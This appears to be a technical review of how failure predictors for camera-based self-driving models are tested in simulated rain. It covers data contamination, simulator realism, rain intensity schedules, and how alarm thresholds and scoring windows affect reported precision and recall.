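Stocco and Tonella trained their networks on images from the simulator. Developers today can instead start from a pretrained encoder, an image network already trained on a very large collection of images, often from the web, which has many photographs of rainy streets. Even if the tester keeps all rainy driving out of the driving model's training data, its encoder has almost certainly trained on images of rain.

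The best evidence on how much this matters comes from research on drawings. CLIP, an encoder that learns to match web images with their captions, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older networks trained on photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP had learned to generalise or had just trained on many drawings. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a web collection used to train such models, and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and graphics. At least 7.9% of the nearly 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions.

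They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had accepted as natural, and another on the same number of random images from the full collection. On test sets of renditions, the model trained on natural images had an accuracy of 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the one trained on random images. This gap was about the same at every training set size from 4 to 57 million images. On natural images, the first model was slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so the filtering hadn't made it worse in general. When they replaced 13 million of its natural training images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%.

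An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call such near-copies "sample contamination" and distinguish them from "domain contamination", where the training data contain different pictures in the same style as the test images. At least 6.4% of the earlier study's pruned data were still renditions. Similarly, deleting a rain test's frames from the pretraining data would do little if millions of other rainy pictures remained.

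*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on related styles affects CLIP's performance on a held-out style. A version of CLIP trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5% on sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%. For clip art, the equivalent last step raised the score from 27.4% to 36.6%. By analogy, an encoder trained on snow and fog but not rain might be partly prepared for rain, though less than one trained on rain.

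Leaking a small part of the held-out condition into training can also lower test accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the training data and tested on sketches of others, accuracy dropped from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that CLIP had learned to associate sketches with only the objects it was trained on as sketches. When the added sketches showed objects outside the list of possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

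Neither study tested weather. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other domains to behave like drawings, but the effect could be smaller for rain because a rainy street differs less from a dry one than a sketch does from a photograph. For the failure predictor, the direction of the effect is also uncertain. An encoder that has learned to recognise rain may make rainy images easy to tell from sunny ones, which would help trigger alarms, but one that has learned to ignore weather would make them harder to tell apart. Exposure to rainy images seems more likely to help the driving model than to harm it.

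Such a test is still fair if the developer wants to know how a car with this encoder copes with rain it hasn't driven in, because the real car will have the same encoder. Rain is a much poorer stand-in for conditions nobody foresaw, since a good result in rain may not carry over to something rare on the web, such as volcanic ash.

The cleanest remedy is to train both networks from scratch, as with DAVE-2, but for larger models this may reduce performance too much to be realistic. A tester could also filter the pretraining images with a weather classifier, following Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Their filter was strict, and 98% of the images it accepted in a check were natural, but at that rate more than a million of the 57 million were not. A weather filter would also have to handle damp roads and distant showers, which are harder to define than drawings. An easier check is to run the same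 test with a pretrained encoder and an untrained one and report both scores. In a simulator, the tester could also invent a disturbance that hardly exists in photographs, such as falling purple flakes.

### The same road in sun and rain

Stocco and Tonella change the weather but not the track, so some of DAVE-2's success may come from having been trained on the same bends. The autoencoder was also trained on the same scenery, which keeps false alarms low on sunny laps. An autoencoder trained on one lap of another track might raise alarms constantly on a new sunny road.

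Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided a similar problem with their rotated digits. Other researchers had used the same digits at every angle, so each test digit had already appeared in training at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak and gave each angle its own digits.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how much driving models benefit from being tested near places they trained on. They used NAVSIMv1, a benchmark of recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A model is given one moment of a drive and plans the next four seconds. The benchmark scores the plan out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and gives it zero if it leaves the road. In the standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues split the scenes by area instead, with all four cities in every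 part, which cut that share to 0.2%.

They trained each model once on the standard split and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the standard version had often trained on other drives through the same places. One of the four models, Ego-MLP, plans only from the car's own motion, without cameras or other sensors. It can't recognise a place, so the drop in its performance indicates how much the change of training data matters for reasons other than having seen the places before.

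| Model | Score, standard split | Score, new split | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For the three models with sensors, most of the drop in score came in places where a drive in the standard training data had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere, the standard versions were no better than the new ones. Latent TransFuser's gain of 2.8 points came from about ten drives in Singapore and disappeared when those drives were excluded. Much of the overall loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

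The models' maps also suggest that they memorise places. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser draw a map of their surroundings as they plan, and about 65% of its area is out of sight. DiffusionDrive's standard version drew the hidden parts of the road almost as accurately as the visible parts, but the version trained on the new split did clearly worse on the hidden parts. Models trained without the map task still did better in familiar places, so they seem to memorise places even without it.

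Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had instead concluded that memorised places were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they removed two simulated towns from training and tested it there in a closed loop, its success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

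Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues scored only recorded scenes, whereas Löwens and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark that adds artificial views from beside the recorded path. Poh and colleagues also didn't repeat this experiment with DrivoR. The disagreement could therefore come from the different benchmark versions or the different models.

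The closed-loop result from the two simulated towns is the closest match to weather tests in a simulator, and it shows no sign that the model memorised places. But that model trained in many towns, while Stocco and Tonella's model trained on only one track, which it is more likely to have memorised.

Their three tracks would be enough to find out. They could train one pair of networks on two tracks in sunshine, then run it on all three in both sun and rain. Sunny laps on the third track would show how many false alarms new scenery causes. Rainy laps on the first two would show the effect of weather alone, and rainy laps on the third would show the combined effect of weather and new scenery. The driving model would first have to manage the third track in sunshine, because otherwise its failures there in rain might have nothing to do with the weather.

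## Making the car fail in simulated rain

Testing failure prediction requires failures, which recordings of ordinary driving seldom contain. Stocco and Calzana therefore added a weather generator and an automatic crash detector to the Udacity simulator so that they could cause failures on demand.

### The weather generator and the crash detector

The simulator runs on a game engine, which can draw thousands of small moving particles with little computation. Stocco and Calzana used these particles for rain, fog and snow, and wrote a script that keeps them around the car so that it never leaves them behind. The number of particles per second rises and falls at a steady rate between limits set for each kind of weather, which are 100 and 10,000 for rain. The simulator also adjusts the sunlight and sky to match the weather. For the day/night cycle, it moves the sun and moon around the scene, which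 changes both the brightness and the shadows.

Each effect loops every 60 seconds. Stocco and Calzana chose this length by trial, so that the car would drive each part of a track in both weak and strong weather. They kept the simulator's default speed limit of 30 mph, at which the car covers about 800 metres in that time. When they combine rain with the day/night cycle, both loops last 60 seconds, so as long as they stay in sync, each level of darkness always comes with the same one or two rain intensities. The car may never drive through light rain in full darkness, for example.

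The simulator detects failures with colliders, the invisible shapes that games use to register contact between objects. If the car's collider touches only the road, the car is on the track. Contact with anything else counts as a crash or a road departure. After a failure, the simulator moves the car to the next waypoint, facing along the road, and the run continues. This method is objective and takes little computation, but it misses milder problems, such as a car weaving across the whole width of the road without leaving it.

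Stocco and Calzana ran three driving models on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs of two laps each, and collected 765 failures. They had trained each model until it could drive several sunny laps without failing. If all the failures happened in the 63 runs with darkness or bad weather, those runs averaged about 12 failures each, or six per lap.

The 765 failures are plenty of data, but they are not all independent tests, since many involve the same driving model at the same few bends. A car that returns to the track while the rain is near its peak may also crash again within seconds, so the scoring ignores a stretch of frames after each failure.

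### How the schedule sets the number of failures

Nobody knows beforehand how much rain will make a driving model fail. If the rain is heavy from the start, the car may crash at the first bend, and the tester will have no safe driving in rain to check for false alarms. The tester therefore increases the rain during the run until the car fails.

The number and timing of failures depend partly on the rain schedule. Suppose that a driving model copes with up to 6,000 particles per second and leaves the road at the next bend in anything heavier. If the rain rises from zero to 10,000 over 30 seconds and falls back over the next 30, it passes 6,000 after about 18 seconds and stays above it for 24. At 30 mph, the car can cover about 325 metres in those 24 seconds, so with a bend every 100 metres it would fail about three times per loop. The same model would never fail if the tester capped the rain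 at 5,000, and it would fail at every bend if the tester held the rain at 10,000.

The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how well a model drives in rain. The rain intensity at which it first fails is a better measure, but it also depends on the road. A model that can no longer detect the edge of the road may still drive along a straight section and fail only at the next bend, when the rain is heavier. If the rain intensifies more slowly, the intensity at failure will be closer to the model's actual limit. A slower increase also leaves more time for an alarm before the failure, which can make a predictor's warnings look earlier.

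A tester can avoid much of this by holding the rain constant during each run and repeating the run at, say, ten intensities, which would take more driving but no extra training. Plotting failures per kilometre against intensity would give a curve that other researchers could compare with their own.

### Rain as a range of intensities

Even such a curve is hard to transfer from one simulator to another, because particles per second is not a measure of rainfall. Rainfall is the volume of water that falls on a given area in a given time, so it depends on the size of the drops and the area they cover:

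rainfall = (drops per second × volume of one drop) / area

If the particles were real drops 2 mm across falling on a patch 10 metres square, 10,000 of them per second would amount to about 1.5 mm an hour, which is light rain. Drops 4 mm across would amount to about 12 mm an hour. How heavy the simulated rain looks depends on how large and opaque each particle is, and the particle rate alone doesn't determine size or opacity.

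Two studies that hold out "rain" can test different things. Stocco and Calzana made the rain so heavy that steering networks could no longer follow the road. Cai and Koutsoukos used rain from the middle of CARLA's 0-to-100 scale, and their network had to judge the distance to a stopped car. A predictor might do well in the first test and badly in the second without the results contradicting each other.

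Photographs have the same problem. *A-BDD* (2024), which presents a dataset of driving photographs with artificial weather, examines the real rain images in BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. Many are hard to tell from fair-weather images and show, for instance, only small puddles on the street. The rain images in *ACDC*, by contrast, come only from stretches where the weather was intense.

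### What the simulators leave out

Besides filling the air with streaks, real rain leaves drops on the lens or windscreen that blur part of the view. The wet road reflects lights and hides lane markings, other vehicles throw up spray, and the tyres lose grip. Rain affects radar less than lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It weakens the lidar's echoes and adds false points to its picture.

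| Effect of rain | Modified Udacity simulator | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks in the air | Yes | Yes |
| Duller light and sky | Yes, automatically | Yes, with separate settings |
| Wet road and puddles | Not described | Yes, with separate settings |
| Drops on the lens | Not described | In the 2026 source code |
| Spray from wheels | Not described | No setting |
| Less tyre grip | Not described | Only if the tester adds it |
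| Weaker lidar and radar | Driving models use only cameras | No |

Weather changes in the CARLA simulator "do not affect physics" and alter only the camera images, according to the manual page *1st. World and client*. A car therefore brakes and corners as well in a downpour as in sunshine. The weather settings include wetness, standing water, fog and wind, but not friction. CARLA's tutorials show how to add slippery patches by hand, using invisible boxes that change the grip of any wheel inside them.

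The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, repeats CARLA's own note that precipitation affects only the colour camera. Researchers who want rain in their lidar data have to add it themselves. *Beam Prediction Based on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does so with a standard formula, in which a pulse of strength I₀ returns from an object at distance R with strength

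I = I₀ × e^(−2αR)

where α grows with the rainfall rate. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the rain twice. If rain halves the echo from a car 50 metres away, it leaves only a quarter of the echo from a car at 100 metres. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) goes into more detail, filling the air with spherical drops of realistic sizes, up to 6 mm, and tracing which laser beams hit them. In the simulator monoDrive, the rain setting weakens lidar without such additions.

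CARLA's rain streaks may also look wrong. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compares heavy rain in CARLA 0.9.14 with a photograph of real rain and finds the simulated streaks far too strong. The researchers redrew them thinner and lighter. CARLA has changed since then, and the file *Weather.h* in its 2026 source code includes a rain effect for the lens.

If a car steers only by camera, it doesn't matter that the simulated rain leaves lidar unaffected, but it does matter that the rain doesn't make the road slippery. In CARLA, unless the tester adds slippery patches, rain can make the car fail only by causing the network to steer wrongly. The same seems to be true of the modified Udacity simulator. On a real road, the car may slide even when the network steers correctly. A predictor that uses camera images could hardly distinguish a wet road with good grip from one with poor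 grip, and these tests don't reveal that weakness.

### Simulated and real rain compared

Stocco and Calzana justify using a simulator by citing Ul Haq and colleagues, who found that driving networks make similar prediction errors on simulated and real images. That finding supports using simulators in general, but using simulated rain requires separate evidence.

*A-BDD* added artificial weather to 1,820 fair-weather photographs and measured how closely the results resembled real rain. It used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes from two sets of images. A smaller distance means the two sets have more similar features, though the score also depends somewhat on the number of images.

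| Images compared with real rain in BDD100K | Distance |
|---|---|
| Real rain | 60.5 |
| Photographs with added grey sky, wet road and lens drops | 62.0 |
| Real overcast weather | 64.9 |
| Real clear weather | 73.6 |
| Best result from Albumentations, a common open-source tool | 80.9 |

The artificial set closest to real rain contains no falling rain. It was only slightly closer than ordinary photographs of cloudy days, which suggests that much of what the network detects as rain is grey light. The images from the open-source tool were further from real rain than the clear photographs were, so adding artificial weather can make an image less realistic. *A-BDD* notes that an earlier, more elaborate program, which draws each streak separately, still left out the overcast sky, wet surfaces, puddles and drops on the lens. The modified Udacity simulator does at least change the sky.

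Artificial rain can also look like fog. *A-BDD* trained a classifier on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sun, and it recognised 87% of the real rain images in *ACDC*. On images that combined every artificial rain effect, including some fog, the classifier labelled 46% as fog and only about 10% as rain at the lightest setting. At the three heaviest settings, it labelled over 91% as fog. If a tester trained on fog and held out this kind of rain, the held-out images might not differ much from the training data.

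Training on the artificial rain helped a little with real rain. A network that labels every pixel of a road scene scored 50.7% on *ACDC*'s rain images, and 52.1% after further training on the best artificial set, which contained rain streaks. This gain probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the team chose the best of 30 training stages by its score on the same images.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a driving model using a video generator instead of a conventional simulator. The generator can redraw a recorded scene with the same road and traffic but different weather. The paper measured error as the average distance between the model's planned path over the next five seconds and the path the car really took. Adding rain to the generated scenes raised this error by only 1.8%. On real recordings of rain, the error was 13% higher than across all real recordings.

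The real rainy drives also differed in traffic and place, so the comparison doesn't show that generated rain is seven times too easy. Such differences can even hide the effect of a condition. The model's error was lower on real night drives than on real drives overall, probably because the roads were emptier. In generated scenes, where the traffic stayed the same, the error was slightly higher at midnight than at noon.

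The generator itself also disturbed the model. Redrawing scenes without changing the weather raised the error by 14%, far more than adding rain did. Wang and colleagues compared ten plans for each real scene with ten for its generated copy. A statistical test found no difference between the two sets in about 70% of scenes, compared with the 95% expected from a perfect generator. Their generator can only turn rain on or off, so a tester can't increase it gradually until the car fails. The videos are also only 128 pixels square, which probably blurs away thin streaks and small drops.

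Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested newer driving models that use a language model to help plan a path. They altered the camera images from 688 recorded scenes with a road user ahead, and counted a collision if the planned path would have hit that road user. On unaltered images, one model, AutoVLA, collided in 16.1% of scenes. With fairly strong artificial rain, made of blurred streaks and a slight haze, the rate was 16.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Fog raised the rate to 20.2%.

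Guo and Song imitated water or dirt on the lens with a dark, blurred disc, which had a larger effect than streaks. AutoVLA collided in 20.9% of scenes when the disc covered the road user, compared with 16.9% when it covered the far side of the image. The disc filled about a third of the image, much more than a raindrop would, but the result suggests that a simulator that draws streaks without putting water on the lens may omit the more dangerous effect of rain.

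On real recordings, AutoVLA collided more often in rain (35.5% of 186 scenes) than by day (15.7%), while another model, Qwen-Drive, collided less often in rain (1.1%) than by day (3.5%). The rainy scenes were not the day scenes with rain added, but different scenes, as in the Waymo recordings that Wang and colleagues used, so rain may not be the cause of either gap. AutoVLA planned to drive further than the human driver had, but by almost the same distance in rain (2.78 metres) as by day (2.67 metres), which would fit other road users simply being closer to the car in the rainy recordings. The tests were also open-loop, so a small error could not grow into a crash.

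None of these three studies included a failure predictor. If real rain differs from simulated rain, both the driving model and the predictor will respond differently, possibly to different features. For example, drops on the lens might make the car fail sooner but change too little of the image to raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error above the threshold.

### Sprayed rain

Test sites that spray water on real sensors offer a middle ground between simulation and driving on open roads. They can repeat a test on demand, and the drops do wet the lens. But the actual rainfall often differs from the site's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European sites. At one, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm an hour. At the other, a setting of 175 mm an hour produced about 139.

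More water doesn't always make the test harder. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. If testers using such equipment raise the intensity until something fails, the hardest conditions could come before the highest setting.

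Xia and colleagues measured their spray at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They judged two paths through the spray most suitable for testing, and these corresponded to real rain of 11.5 and 8.3 mm an hour. A car at 30 mph would cross the area in about half a second, so the area suits tests of single sensors better than drives that end in failure. On a larger site, a tester would need to measure the rain along the car's whole route, because two cars in the same spray may drive through different amounts of rain.

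## Scoring the predictor: thresholds, windows and false alarms

A simulated drive produces a sequence of camera images and a record of the frames in which the car crashed or left the track. Stocco and Calzana scored SelfOracle on these recordings after the drives had ended, so its alarms never slowed or stopped a car. Their scores measure how often an alarm came in time, but not how many failures the alarms would have prevented. The scores also depend on choices about thresholds, time windows and false alarms. Later researchers rescored the same kind of autoencoder on the same recordings, and its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) ranged from 17% to 72%.

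### From reconstruction error to alarm

SelfOracle compares each camera image with the autoencoder's copy of it, pixel by pixel. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, with C colour channels, the reconstruction error is

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

Here x[c][i, j] is the value of colour channel c at pixel (i, j) in the original, x′[c][i, j] is the corresponding value in the copy, and the sum runs over all pixels and channels. Because of the squaring, one pixel off by 0.4 adds as much to the error as four pixels off by 0.2.

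An error of, say, 0.05 means little until the tester knows what errors the autoencoder makes in ordinary driving. Stocco and Calzana therefore collect the errors from sunny driving and fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a hump-shaped curve that allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right:

f(d) = β^α × d^(α−1) × e^(−βd) / Γ(α)

The shape α and rate β determine the curve, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Stocco and Calzana choose the α and β that make the observed errors most likely. They justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error is normally distributed, so the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so the argument is only approximate.

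The fitted curve is most useful for rare, large errors. For example, a set of sunny images may contain no errors above 0.09. Counting errors would then give an estimated false alarm rate of zero for a threshold of 0.09, while the curve still gives such errors a small probability.

In the published example, which uses DAVE-2's training data, α is 15 and β is 392. The average error is α/β, or about 0.038, with a standard deviation of (√α)/β, or about 0.010. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the copy is typically off by about 0.2 per pixel, which is quite rough even in sunshine. The tester picks an accepted false-alarm rate ε and sets the threshold θ so that a share ε of the curve lies above it. This gives θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(d) is the probability of an error of at most d.

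| Accepted false-alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames and raises an alarm when this moving average exceeds the threshold θ. It uses an average because a single odd frame hardly affects the driving. Suppose k is 10 and the error is at its usual 0.038. One frame with an error of 0.10 raises the average only to 0.044, which is too low for an alarm at the 5% setting. Three such frames raise it to 0.057, which is just enough. Stocco and Calzana found that the results changed little for k between 4 and 15.

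This procedure fits the threshold to single images but applies it to averages, which vary less, so the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the target rate. In sunny test runs, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows at the 5% setting, close to the target. At the 1% setting, the rate was only 0.2%, which suggests that the threshold was stricter than intended and may have caused SelfOracle to miss more failures.

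### Windows around a failure

The tester must also decide which alarms count as predictions of a failure. An alarm a minute before the failure is probably unrelated to it, and one a tenth of a second before comes too late to help. Stocco and Calzana divide each recording into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds, and label them by their position relative to the failure. If the car leaves the track at frame 1,000, the labels are as follows.

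| Frames | Label | An alarm here counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 919 | Normal windows | A false alarm |
| 920–949 | Pre-failure window | A correct warning |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Nothing |
| 1,000 | Failure | Nothing |
| 1,001–1,060 | Recovery period | Nothing |

The reaction period gives a person or the car's software time to respond. The recovery period, which Stocco and Calzana call the healing period, gives the car time to settle after the simulator has put it back on the track. At 12 frames per second, a correct warning has to come between about four and seven seconds before the failure. An alarm three seconds before the failure earns no credit, and one eight seconds before counts as false even if the rain was already heavy and the car kept going until it crashed.

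These rules also exclude some failures from the score. A failure has a pre-failure window only if it occurs at least 140 frames, or about 12 seconds, after the previous one. Stocco and Calzana recorded 765 failures, but their results for the variational autoencoder cover only 526 pre-failure windows. The other 239 failures, nearly a third, probably followed too soon after an earlier one, and many of them may have happened in the worst weather.

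Stocco and Calzana assume that the first alarm already makes the car take precautions, so they ignore further false alarms in the windows that directly follow.

### SelfOracle's results

SelfOracle's test had 72 runs, covering every combination of three driving models, eight conditions and three tracks. Of these, 63 had darkness, bad weather or both. In those 63 runs, at the 5% setting, the variational autoencoder gave 405 correct warnings (true positives, TP) and missed 121 failures (false negatives, FN). It also raised 1,027 false alarms (false positives, FP) and gave no warning in 7,622 normal windows (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are calculated from these four counts.

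| Measure | Formula | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 405 / 526 = 77% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1,027 / 8,649 = 11.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 405 / 1,432 = 28% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 41% |

SelfOracle warned of about three quarters of the failures, but nearly three quarters of its alarms were false. A draft of the paper paired the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in ordinary driving. In Stocco and Calzana's own results, the 77% goes with the 4.6% false-alarm rate, and the published version omits the 1% figure.

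An hour of sunny driving has 1,200 three-second windows, so a rate of 4.6% would mean up to 55 false alarms. The 1% setting would reduce this to two or three, but it would also lower recall from 77% to 56%. The threshold in the published example rises by only about a sixth, so many pre-failure windows must have had errors only slightly above the lower threshold.

Precision depends on how often the car fails as well as on how good the predictor is. SelfOracle's results include about 16 safe windows for every pre-failure window. If the two were equally common, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of 87%. Of the three driving models, Chauffeur had the highest recall (81%) and the lowest false positive rate (9.6%) but also the lowest precision, at 20% compared with 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch. Chauffeur failed less often, with 121 scored failures against 196 and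 209 for the other two, so there were fewer failures to predict.

The false positive rate of 11.9% depends heavily on the rule that ignores repeated alarms. Another autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1% setting, and its results cover 16,242 safe windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the 5% setting cover only 8,649. If the 7,593 missing windows were all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the predictor was signalling an alarm during about 53% of safe driving in the injected conditions. Ignoring repeats makes sense if the car stops at the first alarm, but a driver who kept going would hear far more false alarms than the 11.9% rate includes.

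Stocco and Calzana also compared several designs. The table gives their results at the 5% setting for all three driving models together.

| Predictor | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, sun | False positive rate, injected conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 28.3% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 72.4% | 29.8% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 55.9% | 30.2% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
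| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 19.4% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 31.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 12.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

The LSTM, a network with a memory, predicts the current image from the preceding ones, and a large prediction error triggers the alarm. DeepRoad, an earlier method, uses a pretrained encoder to measure how similar a new image is to the training images. Its code wasn't public, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. It took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with about 3 for the autoencoders.

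The LSTM had the highest precision but missed about nine in ten failures. Its threshold was probably the main problem, because it did well on two measures that don't depend on the choice of threshold. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-failure window has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It was 0.915 for the LSTM and 0.924 for the variational autoencoder. AUC-PRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and the LSTM was slightly ahead, with 0.329 against 0.320. With a lower threshold, the LSTM might have caught about as many failures as the autoencoder.

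The same predictor has an AUC-ROC of 0.92 and an AUC-PRC of 0.32. The AUC-PRC is much lower because safe windows are very common, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms, which lower precision. Guessing would give an AUC-ROC of 0.5 but an AUC-PRC of only about 0.03, the share of pre-failure windows in the data.

Comparing a predictor with a simple alternative is often more informative than comparing it with guessing. Advani tested a simple alternative for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. A monitor with access to the network's internal activity had an AUC-ROC of 0.780, well above guessing, but one that used only the network's outputs reached 0.825.

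### Retraining on false alarms

In their 2021 study, Stocco and Tonella aimed to reduce SelfOracle's false alarms without losing correct warnings. They traced many false alarms to parts of the track that are rare in the training images. The autoencoder reconstructs these parts badly, although DAVE-2 drives through them without trouble.

After training in sunshine, the researchers ran another sunny drive and flagged likely false alarms, which were frames with a reconstruction error above the threshold although DAVE-2 appeared to be driving well. They judged its driving by steering uncertainty or by distance from the lane centre. Steering uncertainty was the spread of 128 steering values for the same image, each calculated with different parts of the network switched off. Under the distance measure, DAVE-2 was driving well if the car stayed within 1.5 metres of the lane centre, or within 0.5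 metres on the narrow Jungle track.

DAVE-2 could drive several laps in sunshine without failing, so an alarm there was almost certainly false. Checking steering uncertainty identified 92% of these alarms as likely false, and checking the car's distance from the ideal line identified 91%. The distance check did worse on the Lake track, at 84%, because the simulator draws the ideal line straight between waypoints. A car driving well around a long bend can therefore appear too far from the line.

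Stocco and Tonella then retrained the autoencoders in two ways. Rebalancing adds copies of the flagged images to the training set and removes some of the images that the autoencoder already reconstructs well. In their example, 26 flagged images become 52, and 2,314 others shrink to 1,157. Weighted retraining keeps every image but gives more weight to those with a large reconstruction error, so the training minimises

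L = Σ wᵢ × L(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where L(xᵢ, xᵢ′) is the autoencoder's loss on image i and wᵢ is that image's weight. Weighted retraining doesn't enlarge the training set. It also disturbed the images that the autoencoder already reconstructed well slightly less than rebalancing did.

Finally, they drove in rain to see whether the retrained predictors still gave warnings. They averaged the reconstruction error over one second, usually about 13 frames. The table shows weighted retraining with 16 numbers, the VAE loss and steering uncertainty. Their discussion names this setting as best, partly on the basis of these rain runs. Precision and recall are for three seconds' warning.

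| Track | Likely false alarms (frames) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 142 → 1 | 57% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Jungle | 190 → 30 | 71% → 100% | 59% → 84% |
| Mountain | 116 → 2 | 81% → 100% | 61% → 90% |
| Average | 149 → 11 | 70% → 90% | 73% → 91% |

The average F1 score rose from 69% to 89%. Most of the gain seems to come simply from retraining on the flagged images, since rebalancing did nearly as well. An average of 14 likely false alarms remained, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 90%. When distance replaced steering uncertainty, only 3 likely false alarms remained after weighted retraining, with the same average precision and recall.

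The averages hide large differences between tracks. On Lake, the predictor caught every failure even before retraining, so only precision could improve. After retraining, Lake had the lowest precision with only one likely false alarm left, while Jungle had 100% precision with 30 left. Part of this mismatch may arise because likely false alarms are single frames, and the one-second average can smooth out scattered ones. Precision also depends on the number of failures in rain. On a track with seven scored failures, for example, three false alarms would lower precision to 70%.

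The improvement in recall is harder to explain than the drop in false alarms. Retraining teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct more images well, and the threshold stayed the same, so one would expect fewer alarms in rain too, and no gain in recall. Different test drives may explain some of the improvement. On Jungle, the retrained predictors' recall values are possible with 25 failures, but the earlier values, such as 59% and 77%, are possible with 22 failures and not with 25. The two sets of scores therefore probably come from different rain runs, and the later failures may have been easier to predict.

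Such small numbers also make the results imprecise. If the 84% on Jungle means 21 of 25 failures, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%, even if the failures are independent. If several failures happened at the same bend, the real uncertainty would be larger.

### False alarms in sun and in bad weather

SelfOracle's precision of 28% and the retrained predictor's 90% are not comparable, because the two studies counted false alarms under different conditions. For the 28%, Stocco and Calzana counted false alarms during safe driving in the injected conditions, such as rain, fog or darkness, and reported the false positive rate in sunshine separately. Stocco and Tonella counted correct warnings and missed failures in the rain runs but false alarms only in sunny runs, so an alarm during safe driving in rain did not affect the 90%.

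Suppose a predictor catches 18 of 20 failures in rain, and raises 2 false alarms in the sunny runs and 40 during safe driving in rain. Stocco and Tonella's method counts only the false alarms in the sunny runs, which gives a precision of 18/(18 + 2), or 90%. Stocco and Calzana's method counts the false alarms in the rain runs instead, which gives 18/(18 + 40), or 31%.

The comparison between predictors before and after retraining is less affected, because Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms the same way for both. They give good evidence that retraining reduces false alarms on a familiar sunny track, but they never report how often the retrained predictor raises an alarm while the car is coping with rain, the rate that matters most to anyone planning to drive in rain.

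Two later studies rescored SelfOracle on its own recordings of DAVE-2 driving in bad weather and darkness. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a predictor that tracks which parts of the image influence DAVE-2's steering. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared it with predictors based on steering uncertainty. All the scores below are for a variational autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers.

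| Scored by | Accepted false-alarm rate | Score for each window | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana | 5% | Average | 33% | 76% |
| Stocco and Calzana | 1% | Average | 37% | 55% |
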